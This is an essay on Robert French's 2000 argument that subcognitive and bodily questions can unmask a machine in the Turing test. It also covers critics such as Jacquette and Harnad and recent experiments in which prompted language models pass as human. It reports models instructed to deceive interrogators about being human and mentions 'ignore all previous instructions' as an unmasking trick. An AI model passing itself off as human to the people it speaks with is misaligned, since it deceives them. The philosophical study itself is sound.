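# Robert French's "Peeking Behind the Screen" and how much a Turing test can reveal

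## The Turing test, French's 1990 argument and what the 2000 paper adds

The Turing test is a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and must say which is the person. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in 1950, in the philosophy journal *Mind*, as a replacement for the question of whether machines can think, which he considered too vague to discuss. In *Peeking behind the screen*, the cognitive scientist Robert M. French (2000) argued that typed questions alone can expose any machine that has not lived a human life in a human body. He concluded that harder versions of the test are pointless, and that the standard version is already too hard and too human-centred to measure intelligence in general. The paper is short and relies heavily on an argument French published in *Mind* in 1990.

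### Turing's game and the two claims in it

In Turing's test, an interrogator questions a person and a machine, both out of sight in a separate room and known only as X and Y. The interrogator may ask either one anything. The machine tries to pass for the person, while the person tries to help the interrogator identify them correctly. They communicate by teletype, a keyboard-and-printer link, because Turing wanted to hide skin, hands, hair and other features that he thought had nothing to do with thinking. French compares the link to the screen that hides the player from the jury at music competitions, which is the screen in his title. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad later described the set-up as "symbols-in/symbols-out", since only typed characters pass between the parties.

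Turing also predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. Graham Oppy and David Dowe, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, report that the programs of the late 1990s fell far short of this. Interrogators could expose those that competed for the Loebner Prize, an annual contest modelled on the test, with quite unsubtle questions.

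French made his case in a conference paper, *Subcognitive Probing* (1988), and expanded it in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990). Both papers begin by dividing Turing's position into two claims. The philosophical claim is that any machine that could pass the test would be intelligent. The pragmatic claim is that people will be able to build such a machine fairly soon. French fully accepts the philosophical claim but attacks the pragmatic one. He thinks Turing needed both, because if someone proved that no machine could ever pass, the philosophical claim would still be true but would lose most of its interest.

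French's line of attack was unusual because the best-known critics of the test, John Searle and Ned Block, had granted for the sake of argument that a machine might pass. They imagined machines that converse perfectly and understand nothing. Saygin, Cicekli and Akman, in their survey *Turing Test: 50 Years Later* (2000), credit French with asking whether anything could pass. That dispute now concerns existing systems. In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) describes three views of language models, which are AI systems trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Some people hold that these models have passed the test and show signs of thought, others that they have passed without being intelligent, and others that they have not passed.

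"Passing" the Turing test can mean very different things. Turing's forecast concerned an average interrogator with five minutes, while French's interrogator does research beforehand and knows which questions are hardest for machines. A machine could fulfil Turing's forecast and still fail against French's interrogator every time. French's argument therefore applies to the stricter idea of a machine that nobody can tell from a person by any method, and even if it is sound, it does not refute the forecast as Turing worded it.

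### The argument of 1990

French opens with a parable set on a Nordic island where the only flying animals anyone knows are seagulls. Two philosophers there try to define flight but keep finding counterexamples: a tossed pebble moves through the air, clouds stay aloft, and penguins have wings and feathers. They give up on a definition and devise the Seagull Test. They watch two radar screens, one tracking a real seagull and the other a supposed flying machine, and certify that the machine can fly only if they can never tell which is which. They add that a machine that fails may still be able to fly.

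The seagull test rightly excludes bullets and soap bubbles, but it also excludes helicopters, jet aircraft, bats, hummingbirds and perhaps any seagull from another island. French says the philosophers therefore have a test only for flight as a Nordic seagull does it. He thinks Turing's test is limited in the same way as a test for intelligence. He also objects that Turing's test gives a yes or a no, whereas intelligence comes in degrees, from spiders through sparrows and dogs to adult humans.

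The parable only illustrates French's conclusion; his argument for it starts from what he calls subcognition. Over a lifetime, people build up an associative concept network, in which concepts are linked with different strengths and one idea activates others, mostly without the person noticing. A subcognitive question is one whose answer depends on this network, and French describes such questions as a window on unconscious mental structure.

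French's first example comes from experimental psychology. In a lexical decision task, people see strings of letters and decide as fast as they can whether each is a word. They recognise "butter" faster right after "bread" than after "dog" or a nonsense string, an effect called associative priming. French's interrogator runs the task on a group of people the day before the test and records their average times. She then gives both candidates the same strings and identifies the human as the one whose times are closer to the averages.

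French argues that a machine would fail because nobody can work out in advance how strongly each human concept calls up every other. His example is baking a cake. Even if programmers managed to enter the concepts of opening the flour bin, breaking the eggs, setting the oven and taking out the cake, they would still have to set the strengths of the links to match the order in which people do these things. They would then have to repeat this for every sequence of actions that people know. French calls this perhaps possible in theory but very implausible in practice.

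A critic could object that reaction times have nothing to do with intelligence, so the organisers should forbid the task. French concedes this and turns to rating games. In one, the candidates rate invented words as names for things. In another, they rate one category as an instance of another, such as dry leaves as hiding places or radios as musical instruments. He suggests 3 or 4 out of 10 for the radio, since it makes sounds and people listen to it, and he points out that John Cage once wrote a piece for radios. The candidates could also rate lines of poetry, jokes or advertising slogans. French holds that the answers to these ordinary-looking questions come from the same unconscious network that speeds up the response to "butter".

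French argues that no rule could keep subcognitive questions out of the test. In Turing's own sample dialogue, the interrogator discusses a turn of phrase in a Shakespeare sonnet, which is as subcognitive as anything in the rating games. Anyone who wants to test intelligence will want to ask about categories and analogies, and "these are the very questions" that unmask the machine. Without them, the interrogator could ask only for facts such as the capital of France or the number of sides of a triangle, which would be a poor test of intelligence. In *Moving Beyond the Turing Test* (2012), French still called the attempt to sort fair questions from unfair ones "necessarily doomed to failure".

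It is a good argument about the content of questions. An organiser who banned rating scales would achieve little, since the interrogator could ask in conversation whether a heap of dry leaves is a good place to hide. But the argument doesn't help with the timing task, where the information is in the delay before the answer. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Oppy and Dowe doubt that an interrogator using a teletype could get reliable response times, and add that if she could, the organisers could change the rules to prevent it. A relay that delivered every reply ten seconds after its question would be enough, so French's case has to rest on the rating games.

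French then extends the argument from minds to bodies. He imagines a being exactly like a human except that its eyes are on its knees. Riding a bicycle, crawling on the floor, wearing long trousers and getting down a crowded corridor would all be different for it, so its associations would differ from ours. A Turing test could detect that difference, even though nobody thinks the position of the eyes matters to intelligence. He writes that subcognitive questions will always let the interrogator "peek behind the screen".

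French allows that a machine could pass the test. He thinks it possible in theory to build one that falls off bicycles and tastes strawberries, but assumes that nobody will do so in the foreseeable future. He also believes that any intelligent being needs subcognition, in the form of some unconscious network of overlapping concepts, because categories have no sharp boundaries (someone who has not eaten for ten days may count shoes as food). This network need not resemble ours, so he objects to a test that can be passed only with one that is like ours.

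### Jacquette's objection

The philosopher Dale Jacquette replied in *Who's Afraid of the Turing Test* (1993) that French had misjudged the test's purpose. Turing offered passing the test as a sufficient condition for intelligence. According to Jacquette, French's criticism works only if passing is also a necessary condition, so that whatever fails is not intelligent. Jacquette also called it unscientific to reject the test because machines cannot pass it, since this assumes without evidence that intelligent machines are possible. French answered in a two-page note, *Refocusing the debate on the Turing test* (1995).

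The first charge seems to me mostly mistaken about the 1990 paper. French's island philosophers say that failing the Seagull Test proves nothing, and French accepts that whatever passes Turing's test is intelligent. Oppy and Dowe read him as saying that the test sets a sufficient condition that is uninteresting because no machine will ever meet it. One can hold that view without treating passing the test as necessary for intelligence. But French invited the misreading by calling the philosophical claim an "operational definition" of intelligence, since a definition normally gives conditions that are both necessary and sufficient. *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* cites him as an example of the orthodox view that a machine thinks if *and only if* it matches a human in the game.

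The second charge is harder to answer. The Seagull Test looks absurd because everyone already agrees that helicopters fly. In 1993 there was no machine that everyone agreed was intelligent and that would have failed Turing's test, so readers could not check the parable's assumption that an intelligent machine could fail. French's examples of spiders and dogs help a little. These animals have some intelligence and would certainly fail, so the test misses some kinds of intelligence, but they don't show whether it would miss any in a machine.

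### What the 2000 paper changes

Several ideas that readers may associate with the title of the 2000 paper come from 1990. These include the phrase about peeking behind the screen, polling people in advance, and the example of a being with eyes on its knees, which the 2000 paper changes to a man with unusual views on skinned knees. In the 1988 version, the interrogator compared the candidates with a single assistant, so her comparison depended on one person's quirks.

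"Peeking Behind the Screen" introduces the term "human subcognitive profile" for the distribution of answers that a random sample of people gives to a list of subcognitive questions. It adds questions about smells, such as whether fresh bread smells nicer than a mown lawn, and small experiments that candidates carry out on their own bodies and report on. French had earlier used the link between body and mind to show that the test is parochial. He now also uses it against Harnad and others who wanted to remove the screen and test the machine's body directly.

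"Peeking Behind the Screen" pairs its new target with a new parable, the Rock Test. A committee certifies as strong anyone who can lift a 5,000-pound rock with bare hands. Critics worry that somebody might manage it by a trick, so the committee raises the weight to 25 tonnes. Since nobody will ever lift either rock, the change makes no difference. The Rock Test illustrates the point about harder tests better than the seagull parable does, but it doesn't illustrate human-centredness, because a rock gives no kind of lifter an advantage.

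In the 2000 paper, French also distinguishes building an intelligent machine from testing one. He doubts that anyone could build a mind from explicit symbols alone, because the effects of subcognition are too numerous and tangled to write down. But he thinks symbols are enough for testing, because typed questions can probe levels of cognition far below the symbolic one.

The 2000 paper leaves out two parts of the 1990 argument. Omitting the timing task weakens the argument little, because organisers could easily block that task. Omitting the argument against a ban on subcognitive questions matters more. French now says only that the test includes such questions "as it must", and readers have to go back to the 1990 paper for the reason.

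### The argument step by step

Set out as premises, the argument of 2000 runs as follows.

1. People's answers to subcognitive questions depend on associations that they have formed through experience of the world.
2. People of one culture give broadly similar answers.
3. The interrogator may poll people from the human candidate's population before the test, and may ask both candidates as many of the questions as she likes.
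4. A machine that has not lived a human life cannot reproduce the pattern of answers. It may guess a few correctly but will drift from the profile over a long list.
5. Differences of body show in the answers too, both because bodies shape associations and because some questions ask directly about bodily sensations.

French infers from the first four that the interrogator will always be able to pick out a machine without human experience. From the fifth, he adds that such experience requires a body very like ours, so the chance of any machine actually passing is "virtually non-existent". He also uses the fifth to argue against harder tests, since there is no need to look at the body if typed questions already reveal it. He still holds that a machine that did pass would be intelligent, and that failure shows nothing, because intelligent people from other cultures or with disabilities might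 also fail.

His last conclusion is that the test measures "culturally oriented human intelligence" and is a poor guide to intelligence in general. This follows from the five premises only if we also assume that something could be intelligent without having lived as people do, an assumption Jacquette had challenged.

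## Polling people first: how the interrogator compares the answers

An interrogator who only chats with the candidates may never notice that one of them has odd associations. In 2000, French therefore gave her a method consisting of a list of questions, a poll and a rule for choosing between the candidates.

### The questions

French gives 23 sample questions, each answered on a scale from 1 to 10. Three ask how good the invented name "Flugly" would be for a glamorous Hollywood actress, for an accountant in a W. C. Fields film (Fields was an American comedian who played bad-tempered characters) and for a child's teddy bear. Seven ask the candidate to rate one thing as another, including marbles as eyes, newspapers as fly swatters and banana splits as medicine. The other thirteen are about smells, such as those of the ocean, a hospital corridor, a wet bath towel and burning rubber.

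French expects most people to find Flugly awful for the actress, good for the accountant and fine for the bear. He argues that a made-up word partly activates real words that sound like it. For a teddy bear, these include "fluffy" and "cuddly". "Ugly" becomes active too, but mostly through the Ugly Duckling, which people find lovable. The accountant's name works because readers can imagine Fields calling it out. French says only that the name doesn't work for the actress, just as Archibald Leach didn't work for the actor the studios renamed Cary Grant. In *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, French and Labiouse (2001) attributed this to the guttural "g" and the "ugly" inside the name. They thought Natalya Fluviana could be a film star's name.

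The echo of "ugly" in "Flugly" thus spoils the name for an actress but not for a bear. French concludes that no explicit rules determine such ratings. But he reports no poll about Flugly, and he explains the ratings only after deciding what they would be. If people had disliked the name for a bear, the echo of "ugly" would have explained that just as well. The interrogator's poll would have to show that people agree as French assumes.

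The interrogator would probably learn most from questions whose answers people agree on but a machine could not easily guess. Nearly everyone presumably prefers the smell of fresh bread to that of burning rubber, but a machine could guess that. People may well disagree about the smell of fried garlic or the inside of a new car, so a machine's strange answer would pass for personal taste. French does not sort his questions this way and relies on having a great many of them.

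In a review of the Turing test for *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, also from 2000, French added questions with only two possible answers, such as whether "trubhead" is a compliment or an insult and whether "blutch" or "farfaletta" is the prettier word.

### The poll and the decision rule

Before the test, the interrogator draws a fairly large random sample from the population that the human candidate will come from and asks these people every question on her list. Their answers give her the human subcognitive profile. On the day of the test, she asks both candidates the same questions and names as the human whichever of them is "statistically closest" to the profile. French said in 1990 that the closer candidate would "almost certainly" be the human, and in 2000 that this method always works if the list is long enough.

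The machine can't avoid the comparison by claiming to come from another culture. French assumed in 1990 that the interrogator, the human candidate and the people polled all share one culture, and that the machine is trying to pass as a member of it. If a candidate said it spoke no English, the interrogator would know at once that the other candidate was the person.

French and Labiouse added a step in 2001. Before the test, the interrogator runs her questions through any program known to be good at them and drops those it answers as people do. This makes the list much harder for that program. The step helps less against a machine she could not try beforehand, because she cannot know which questions it will answer as people do.

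French described the comparison in different ways over the years. In 1990 the interrogator compared the candidates with the "averaged answers" of the people she had polled. In 2000 she used the distribution of their answers. In 2001 French and Labiouse went back to average ratings and took the candidate furthest from them to be the computer, though a rule based on averages can pick the wrong candidate.

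### Testing the rule with numbers

The following example is not from French's paper. Suppose the list has 50 questions, and people's answers to each one have a standard deviation of 2 points, so a typical person is about 2 points away from the average. For each candidate, the interrogator squares the difference between each answer and the average for that question, then adds up the squares. The expected square for one question is the square of the candidate's systematic error plus the square of the candidate's own spread.

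A person from the population has no systematic error and a spread of 2, which gives an average score of 4 per question, or 200 over 50 questions. A machine whose answers centre on a point 3 points away from the human average, with a spread of 1, scores 9 plus 1 per question, or 500 in all, so the rule correctly identifies it as the machine. The long list matters because with only five questions, chance would put this machine closer to the human average than the person in roughly 6 percent of games. With 50, that would practically never happen.

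A machine that always gives the average answer scores 0, so an interrogator who follows the rule will pick it as the human every time. No real person answers like that, because everyone has some unusual tastes. A machine can also win without knowing the averages exactly. If it is off by 1.5 points with a spread of 1, it scores about 163 and will beat the human candidate in about four games out of five.

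French would reply that a machine without human experience could not know the averages, and the example does not show that it could. The example does show a fault in the rule, which lets a machine win by giving the average answer to every question. Referring to a distribution does not by itself fix this. If "statistically closest" means "most probable given the distribution", the averaging machine still wins, because the average is the most probable answer to each question when the answers follow a bell curve.

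The interrogator can fix this by checking whether a candidate's scatter is typical of a person. To do so, the interrogator divides the squared distance by the variance, which is 4 here. If people's answers are independent and follow a normal distribution, a person will score about 50, give or take 10. The first machine scores 125 and the averaging machine scores 0, so neither now looks like a person.

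| Candidate | Squared distance from the averages | Divided by the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Person from the population | 200 | 50 |
| Machine off by 3 points, spread of 1 | 500 | 125 |
| Machine that always gives the average | 0 | 0 |
| Machine off by 1.5 points, spread of 1 | about 163 | about 41 |
| Machine that reproduces the full human distribution | 200 | 50 |

French comes close to this repair in one sentence of the 2000 paper, where the interrogator eliminates any candidate whose associations are "significantly different" from the profile. He does not say that a candidate can also be suspicious for matching the profile too closely.

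The repaired rule cannot detect a machine that reproduces the full distribution. It also misses the machine that is off by 1.5 points in a single game, but would detect it over repeated games. Over 20 games with 20 different people, the average human answer to each question would usually be within half a point of the poll, while a machine that kept making the same errors would still be off by 1.5 points.

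However, a real person's answers are not independent. Some people rate everything generously. If a general tendency of this kind accounted for a quarter of the variance, about one person in a hundred would score as badly as the machine that is off by 3 points. But the interrogator can also use such patterns. Someone who dislikes the smell of burning paper, for example, may well dislike the smell of burning pine needles too. A machine that drew each answer separately from the right distribution would have the right spread on every question, but its answers would lack these correlations.

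To check for this, she needs a much bigger poll. French and Labiouse asked 26 undergraduates at one university to rate lawyers as sharks, telephones, kangaroos and other things. With a standard deviation of 2, the average of 26 ratings has a standard error of about 0.4 points. But 26 people would be far too few to show how the answers to 50 questions are correlated, since 50 questions make 1,225 pairs.

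### Whether this is still the standard test

French calls his version the standard Turing test, "rigorously administered". By "standard" he means mainly that the screen stays in place. French and Labiouse replace Turing's average interrogator with "a very smart woman" who keeps up with the latest techniques in artificial intelligence and psychology.

In a 1990 footnote, French pointed out that Turing set no time limit when he described the game and mentioned five minutes only in his forecast. French thought a reasonable extension of the test would include the length of questioning as a parameter. He had kept his own list to between 50 and 100 questions in the spirit of the five minutes, though he did not think he had to. A candidate would then have three to six seconds per question, which is enough time to give a rating but nothing else. He quoted the words "average interrogator" in the footnote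 without discussing them.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Oppy and Dowe treat the length of the game, the number of exchanges and the pass rate as adjustable. They add that a machine must succeed over many trials against an interrogator who knows that one of the two candidates is a machine. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) define the standard test more narrowly, with a lay interrogator, a lay human candidate, a machine and a five-minute limit. But they say that Turing was vague about how to run the test and left open whether the participants should be laypeople or experts.

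Turing's rules do not forbid the interrogator to prepare, so French's procedure seems legitimate. But the machine's builders could also prepare, by running their own polls and storing the results. French saw this in 1990, and answered that the interrogator can always invent words that the builders never asked about. Polling therefore helps her only if the machine cannot work out the answers to new questions from the information it already has.

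### What ordinary interrogators achieve

Jones and Bergen ran 1,023 games with 126 students and 158 people recruited online, and first released the results as a preprint in 2025. Each interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine side by side for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5 had instructions to act as an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Interrogators took it for the human in 73 percent of its games. They took ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, for the human in 23 percent of its games, so they were not just guessing.

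Turing's forecast that interrogators would be right at most 70 percent of the time has come true, about 25 years later than he predicted. Interrogators were right in only 27 percent of games against GPT-4.5 with its persona, and in 64 percent without it, when the model was instructed only to convince them it was human.

These interrogators did nothing like what French recommends, since they had neither a long list of questions nor a profile to compare the answers with. In 61 percent of games they made small talk, for example about the other party's day or job, and in half they asked about opinions, emotions, humour or experiences. Questions about human experiences were among the least effective. This is only weak evidence against French's expectation that machines will fail on such questions, because an interrogator who hears one answer about being in love can judge only whether it sounds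 plausible. The interrogators did best when they typed something strange or used a trick such as telling the candidate to ignore all previous instructions.

When Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 15-minute games and the newer GPT-5, interrogators still took the model for the human 59 percent of the time, even though the typical conversation had grown from 8 messages to 22. Jones and Bergen write that a machine that reaches 50 percent in a three-party test is indistinguishable from a human, but this is true only for the interrogators who took part.

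### Leaving the judging to a program

French's interrogator needs skill to write the list, but afterwards she only has to do arithmetic, which a computer could do for her. This became an objection to another version of the test. In *Naive psychology and the inverted Turing test* (1996), Stuart Watt argued that Turing's test depends on "naive psychology", people's evolved ability to understand and predict one another. This ability biases interrogators towards seeing a mind in the machine. Watt proposed to study it by inverting the test, so that the machine judges who is human. It passes if it tells people from machines as well as a human judge does.

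French replied the same year in a comment titled "The Inverted Turing Test: a simple (mindless) program that could pass it". His 2000 procedure shows how such a program could work. It would hold a list of subcognitive questions and the human profile, put the questions to both candidates and calculate whose answers fit the profile. It would need no naive psychology, so passing the inverted test would not show that a machine has any. The program's weakness is that its success depends on answers somebody must first collect from real people.

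Programs now outperform people as judges, though by other means. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested various programs on 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's experiment. The human interrogators had been right 54.6 percent of the time. GPTZero, a commercial detector that measures how probable each word would be for a language model, was right 89.4 percent of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, 77.9 percent. When the machine had a persona, accuracy fell to 59 percent for Claude and about 40 percent for the human interrogators, while GPTZero did as well as before.

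GPTZero seems to detect language models specifically, since it was right about ELIZA only 59 percent of the time, while Claude recognised ELIZA in every game. Hager and colleagues also warn that the better judges are newer than the models they judged and may have been trained on such models' output. They ask whether the inverted test can measure understanding of minds if a statistical program does so well at it. French made much the same objection in 1996, though he had no such program to cite.

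Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, compared statistical and human judgement more directly. They collected answers written by people and by GPT-5 to questions about short stories involving deception, irony or misunderstanding, and kept only the correct ones. They showed each of 1,920 people one human answer and one GPT-5 answer to the same question. Half of these people had to pick out the human's answer, and the other half had to pick out the machine's.

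A simple statistical classifier using 12 features of the language distinguished human answers from machine answers with 92.5 percent accuracy. People did far worse, scoring 0.77 when looking for the machine's answer and only 0.27 when looking for the human's, on a sensitivity scale where 0 means guessing. GPT-5 scored about 2 as a judge on the same scale. The human judges still gave a lot of weight to length, which had been a good clue for identifying the older GPT-4 but was not for GPT-5. The classifier relied more on punctuation, which was denser in GPT-5's answers, and on typing errors, which were more common in people's.

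This supports French's view that systematic comparison can succeed where an interrogator's impressions fail, but not his claim about subcognition, because commas and typing errors are not evidence of what someone associates with teddy bears. A machine with perfectly human associations could fail this classifier by punctuating too carefully. The task also did not require GPT-5 to imitate a person, whereas a candidate in a Turing test would have to, and could make some typing errors on purpose. French's questions would remove such clues, since a rating from 1 to 10 contains no punctuation or spelling, and the interrogator would have to judge the candidate by its associations alone.

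## Questions that detect a body, and the case against harder tests

The smell questions on French's list already favour a candidate with a nose. In the 2000 paper, French adds questions that ask the candidates to do something with their bodies and report what happens. He offers these as a reply to people who thought a typed test too easy, above all Stevan Harnad, who wanted to test the machine as a robot.

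### Harnad's levels

In *Other Bodies, Other Minds* (1991), Harnad describes a Total Turing Test. To pass, a machine must be able to do everything people can do in the real world of objects and other people, in a way that nobody can distinguish from how people do it. He later made this test one level in a series, which he explains in *Minds, Machines and Turing* (2001).

| Level | What the machine must match |
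|---|---|
| t1 ("t" for "toy") | A fragment of human ability, such as playing chess |
| T2 | Everything a person can do in written correspondence |
| T3, the Total Turing Test | Also everything a person can do with a body |
| T4 | Also the internal workings of the body and brain, though possibly in synthetic materials |
| T5 | Also the physical make-up, down to the last electron |

T2 is the standard Turing test, but Harnad makes it much stricter than Turing's party game. The machine must be able to correspond with many people for a lifetime. He considers it scientifically meaningless to fool 70 percent of people once.

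Harnad's main reason for preferring T3 is what he calls the symbol grounding problem. Someone who tried to learn a language from a dictionary written entirely in that language would go from one string of symbols to the next without learning what any of them meant. Harnad concludes that a speaker must connect some words with things directly, by picking the things out and handling them. A program that only exchanges text cannot do this. If a pen-pal enclosed a blue object with a letter and asked for comments, a computer without sensors could not give any.

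Harnad also relies on John Searle's Chinese Room. Searle imagines carrying out by hand a program that lets a computer correspond perfectly in Chinese. He would produce the right replies without understanding a word, so he argues that running the program cannot give a computer understanding either. Harnad accepts this argument against T2, but only for a machine that passes purely by running a program. He thinks the argument does not apply to a T3 robot, because Searle cannot turn himself into the robot's sensors and motors by following rules.

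Harnad sees no need to go beyond T3. He imagines nine friends of forty years who turn out to be artificial, three each at T3, T4 and T5, and asks which of them could safely lose their civil rights. He answers that none could, because people credit each other with minds without inspecting each other's brains.

French is wrong to say that a machine would immediately fail T3 if it did not look like the human candidate. T3 concerns abilities, so a robot with a metal face could pass. Harnad had said in 1991 that a candidate's looks are not a good enough reason to deny that it has a mind.

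### Schweizer's test

Paul Schweizer thinks that even T3 is too weak. In *The Truly Total Turing Test* (1998), he objects that it examines individual machines in a setting of intelligent behaviour that people have created. He would rather test whether machines of that type could create such a setting themselves. In *The Externalist Foundations of a Truly Total Turing Test* (2012), he gives the example of a chess program that beats us. People invented games, then chess, then the program, and a program of that type could have done none of this. To pass Schweizer's test, a community of machines would have to start without language, as our ancestors did, and develop a language and culture of their own.

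French treats this as one more pointless attempt to make the test harder, which seems unfair to the idea, at least as Schweizer later developed it. Schweizer says that intelligent Martians would already have passed by developing a language on Mars. They would do badly on questions about teddy bears and burning rubber. French himself complains that the standard test is too human-centred, so he had some reason to welcome one that Martians could pass.

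### The Rock Test as a reply to Harnad

French uses the Rock Test to argue against harder tests in general. If nobody can lift the first rock, replacing it with a heavier one changes nothing. Similarly, he thinks T3 is unnecessary because the impostors it would catch could never have passed T2.

The comparison works only if no impostor can pass T2. It also treats a test only as a way to certify machines, while Harnad also means his levels to be targets for scientists who try to explain the mind by building something with the same abilities. A scientist who aims at T3 has to work on perception and movement as well as language, and may learn a lot from this even if no machine ever passes.

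### The four experiments

French has to show that typed questions can already reveal a body. He gives four examples, which he keeps separate from the human subcognitive profile. These questions test for physical features that are "clearly irrelevant to cognition", and the interrogator can often find the right answer by trying the experiment on herself.

In the finger experiment, the candidates press their palms together as if praying, then fold down both middle fingers so that the middle knuckles meet, keeping each other pair of fingertips together. They move the remaining fingers one at a time and report what happens. People find they cannot separate their ring fingers. French says that a machine without hands could know this only if it had complete knowledge of the hand's muscles and a theory of how they move.

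A machine might need all that to work out the answer, but it could also have read the answer somewhere. The answer takes one sentence, it is the same for nearly everyone, and French prints it straight after the question, so publication spoils this experiment. The interrogator can vary it, for instance by asking the candidates to fold down their index fingers instead, but one good written account of how the fingers depend on each other would cover all the variants. Publication affects questions about invented names less, because the interrogator can always make up another name.

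The cola question asks what a mouthful of Coca-Cola feels most like: a cup of cold water poured on your head, a slap on the backside, a foot waking up after being asleep, or a mouthful of cold soup. Everyone French asked chose the foot, though he doesn't say how many people he asked. The soup is a good decoy because it is also a cold liquid in the mouth. A machine that guessed at random would be right one time in four, and would get ten such questions right about once in a million attempts.

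But the machine may be able to work out the right answer from words alone, since French himself calls the feeling in the foot "pins and needles" and people also describe fizzy drinks as prickly or tingling. I still think this is the best of the four examples, because the interrogator can make up comparisons that nobody has written about, and people can answer them from memory without hesitation. A machine would then depend on how much people reveal about such sensations when they write about other things.

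The blind-spot experiment relies on the blind spot each eye has where the optic nerve joins it. The candidates put their noses on an X on the computer screen, which according to French lets the interrogator know exactly where their blind spots are. She then briefly flashes small letters at various places on the screen and asks what they were. A person will miss the letters that fall on a blind spot, while a machine without one will report them all.

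As described, this would not work. The position of the nose shows roughly where the eyes are, but the blind spot moves whenever the eye turns. With both eyes open, one may see what the other misses. Hardly anyone can read small letters from a nose's length away, so a person would miss many of them because they were blurred, not because they fell in the blind spot. The interrogator could fix these problems by asking the candidates to sit back, cover one eye and stare at a cross.

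French concedes that a machine with a good enough theory of the human eye could predict which letters a person would miss and claim not to have seen them. He answers that this would be "a very strange design" for a mechanical eye, just as he sees no reason to build a robot hand whose ring fingers stick. Both remarks are true of engineers who want a good eye or a good hand, but engineers who want to win a Turing test have an obvious reason to imitate human defects. They don't have to build the defects, since they can program the machine to ignore letters in a certain region.

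In the last experiment, the candidates hold an open hand upright along the ridge of the nose and move forward until the hand touches the screen, so that each eye sees only its own side. French says the interrogator could then run experiments to reveal that one candidate's brain has a left and a right half. He doesn't say what these experiments are or what people would answer. Each human eye sends signals to both halves of the brain, so separating the eyes' views does not separate the halves. A person and a machine would presumably both read out the letters on both sides.

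### Whether the experiments keep to the rules

French allows only text, not pictures, and he regards the change from teletype to computer screen as very minor. But in the two screen experiments, the interrogator learns mainly from where the letters appear and for how long, much as she learned from delays in French's earlier timing task. Printing every message on paper would preserve all the symbols but make both experiments impossible. French compares the interrogator to a physicist who bounces particles off atoms, and in these experiments she uses the screen as laboratory equipment.

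The finger and cola questions would still be allowed, since both the instructions and the answers are in words. They don't break Turing's rule that the interrogator "cannot demand practical demonstrations", which Harnad quotes in *The Annotation Game* (2008), because she never sees the candidate's fingers. She only gets a report, which a machine could make up.

A human candidate who has lost a finger or never tasted a fizzy drink may also answer wrongly, just as French's man with eyes on his knees would give odd answers about bicycles. French accepts this because the only aim is to identify the machine. However, the interrogator must name one candidate as the human. If the human has unusual hands and the machine has read about ordinary ones, she will choose the machine. She reduces this risk for the rating questions by polling the human candidate's own population, but French has no poll for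 the questions about the body.

### Building a mind and testing one

French's distinction between building an intelligent machine and testing one also bears on T3. French thinks that a program that spelled out everything behind choosing a dress or making a slip of the tongue would face a combinatorial explosion, with more combinations than it could handle. A test by typed symbols needs far less, because words can reveal things that can't be built from words. For example, a doctor can often tell over the telephone that a caller has broken a wrist.

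This is a good reply to one argument for T3. If Harnad is right that a machine needs sensors and limbs for its words to mean anything, engineers would have to build a robot. But the interrogator would not have to look at it, as long as typed answers would reveal the lack of a body.

Harnad largely agrees that the lack of a body would show. In 1991 he saw "strong reasons to doubt" that a device could pass the typed test (T2) if it could not also pass the robotic one (T3). He added that the robotic abilities might be needed even if they stayed latent and the test never examined them directly. In 2001 he cited French's 1990 paper in support and hypothesized that only a candidate with T3 abilities could pass T2. In 2008 he asked whether a pen-pal's answers would break down "if we questioned it too closely" about the details of sensory and bodily experience, which is nearly French's own method.

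French therefore misleadingly says that Harnad wanted T3 because a mindless machine could pass T2. That was Harnad's fallback position, as his reply to an earlier critic shows. In *Reaping the Whirlwind* (1993), Larry Hauser had found the case for a robotic test unconvincing. By Harnad's account, one of Hauser's objections was that it is incoherent to hold both that T2 requires robotic abilities and that T2 is insufficient evidence of intelligence. Harnad replied that he does accept T2 as evidence, unless a pure program passes it, contrary to his hypothesis. He would then side with Searle and deny that the program had a mind.

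French and Harnad disagree mainly about what to conclude if a machine without a body passes the Turing test. French would call the machine intelligent, although he thinks it practically impossible for one to pass. Harnad thought a pass unlikely, and he would not call the machine intelligent even if it passed.

French's experiments also cause a problem for Harnad that French does not mention. A T3 robot may differ from us inside, but T3 includes T2, so the robot must also answer the question about ring fingers as a person would. It would fail unless it had hands like ours or lied about them. If such questions are fair, T3 is harder than Harnad supposed and comes close to T4. Harnad admits that the border between the two is fuzzy, and wonders which side blushing belongs on.

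Harnad has since changed his position because of language models. In *Language writ large* (2025), he admits that what ChatGPT can do surprised him, but denies that it understands. In a blog post of December 2025, *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, he writes that language models "pass T2 by cheating", since they draw on a superhuman database of text by people who have bodies. He thus abandons the hypothesis that only something with T3 abilities could pass T2, so his case for T3 now depends on his fallback position. Saying that the models pass T2 also seems generous by his own standard of a lifetime's correspondence, which no model has yet met.

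If Harnad is now right, a model has passed the Turing test by a trick, and a harder test makes sense after all. French could answer that no interrogator has used his method on the models.

### Asking about the body without a prepared list

In a pilot study by Segersven and Arminen, *Can a machine talk the talk though not climb the rock?* (2025), rock climbers asked whatever questions they thought would distinguish ChatGPT-4 from a fellow climber. The model passed as a climber on several topics, but its answers about bodily experience revealed that it wasn't one. Segersven and Henttonen's *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) adds that the model was fluent in climbing slang and facts but could not talk convincingly about fear and the discipline of training.

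French would have expected this. But Segersven and Henttonen's own experiment, which they ran in Finland in May 2026 with the newer ChatGPT 5.2, came out differently. Of 36 games, the judge was right in 17, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. In each game, the judge typed questions in Finnish to a person and the model for at least three rounds. There was no time limit, and games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. The model followed model-written instructions for passing as human, and the software had it match the length of the person's answers.

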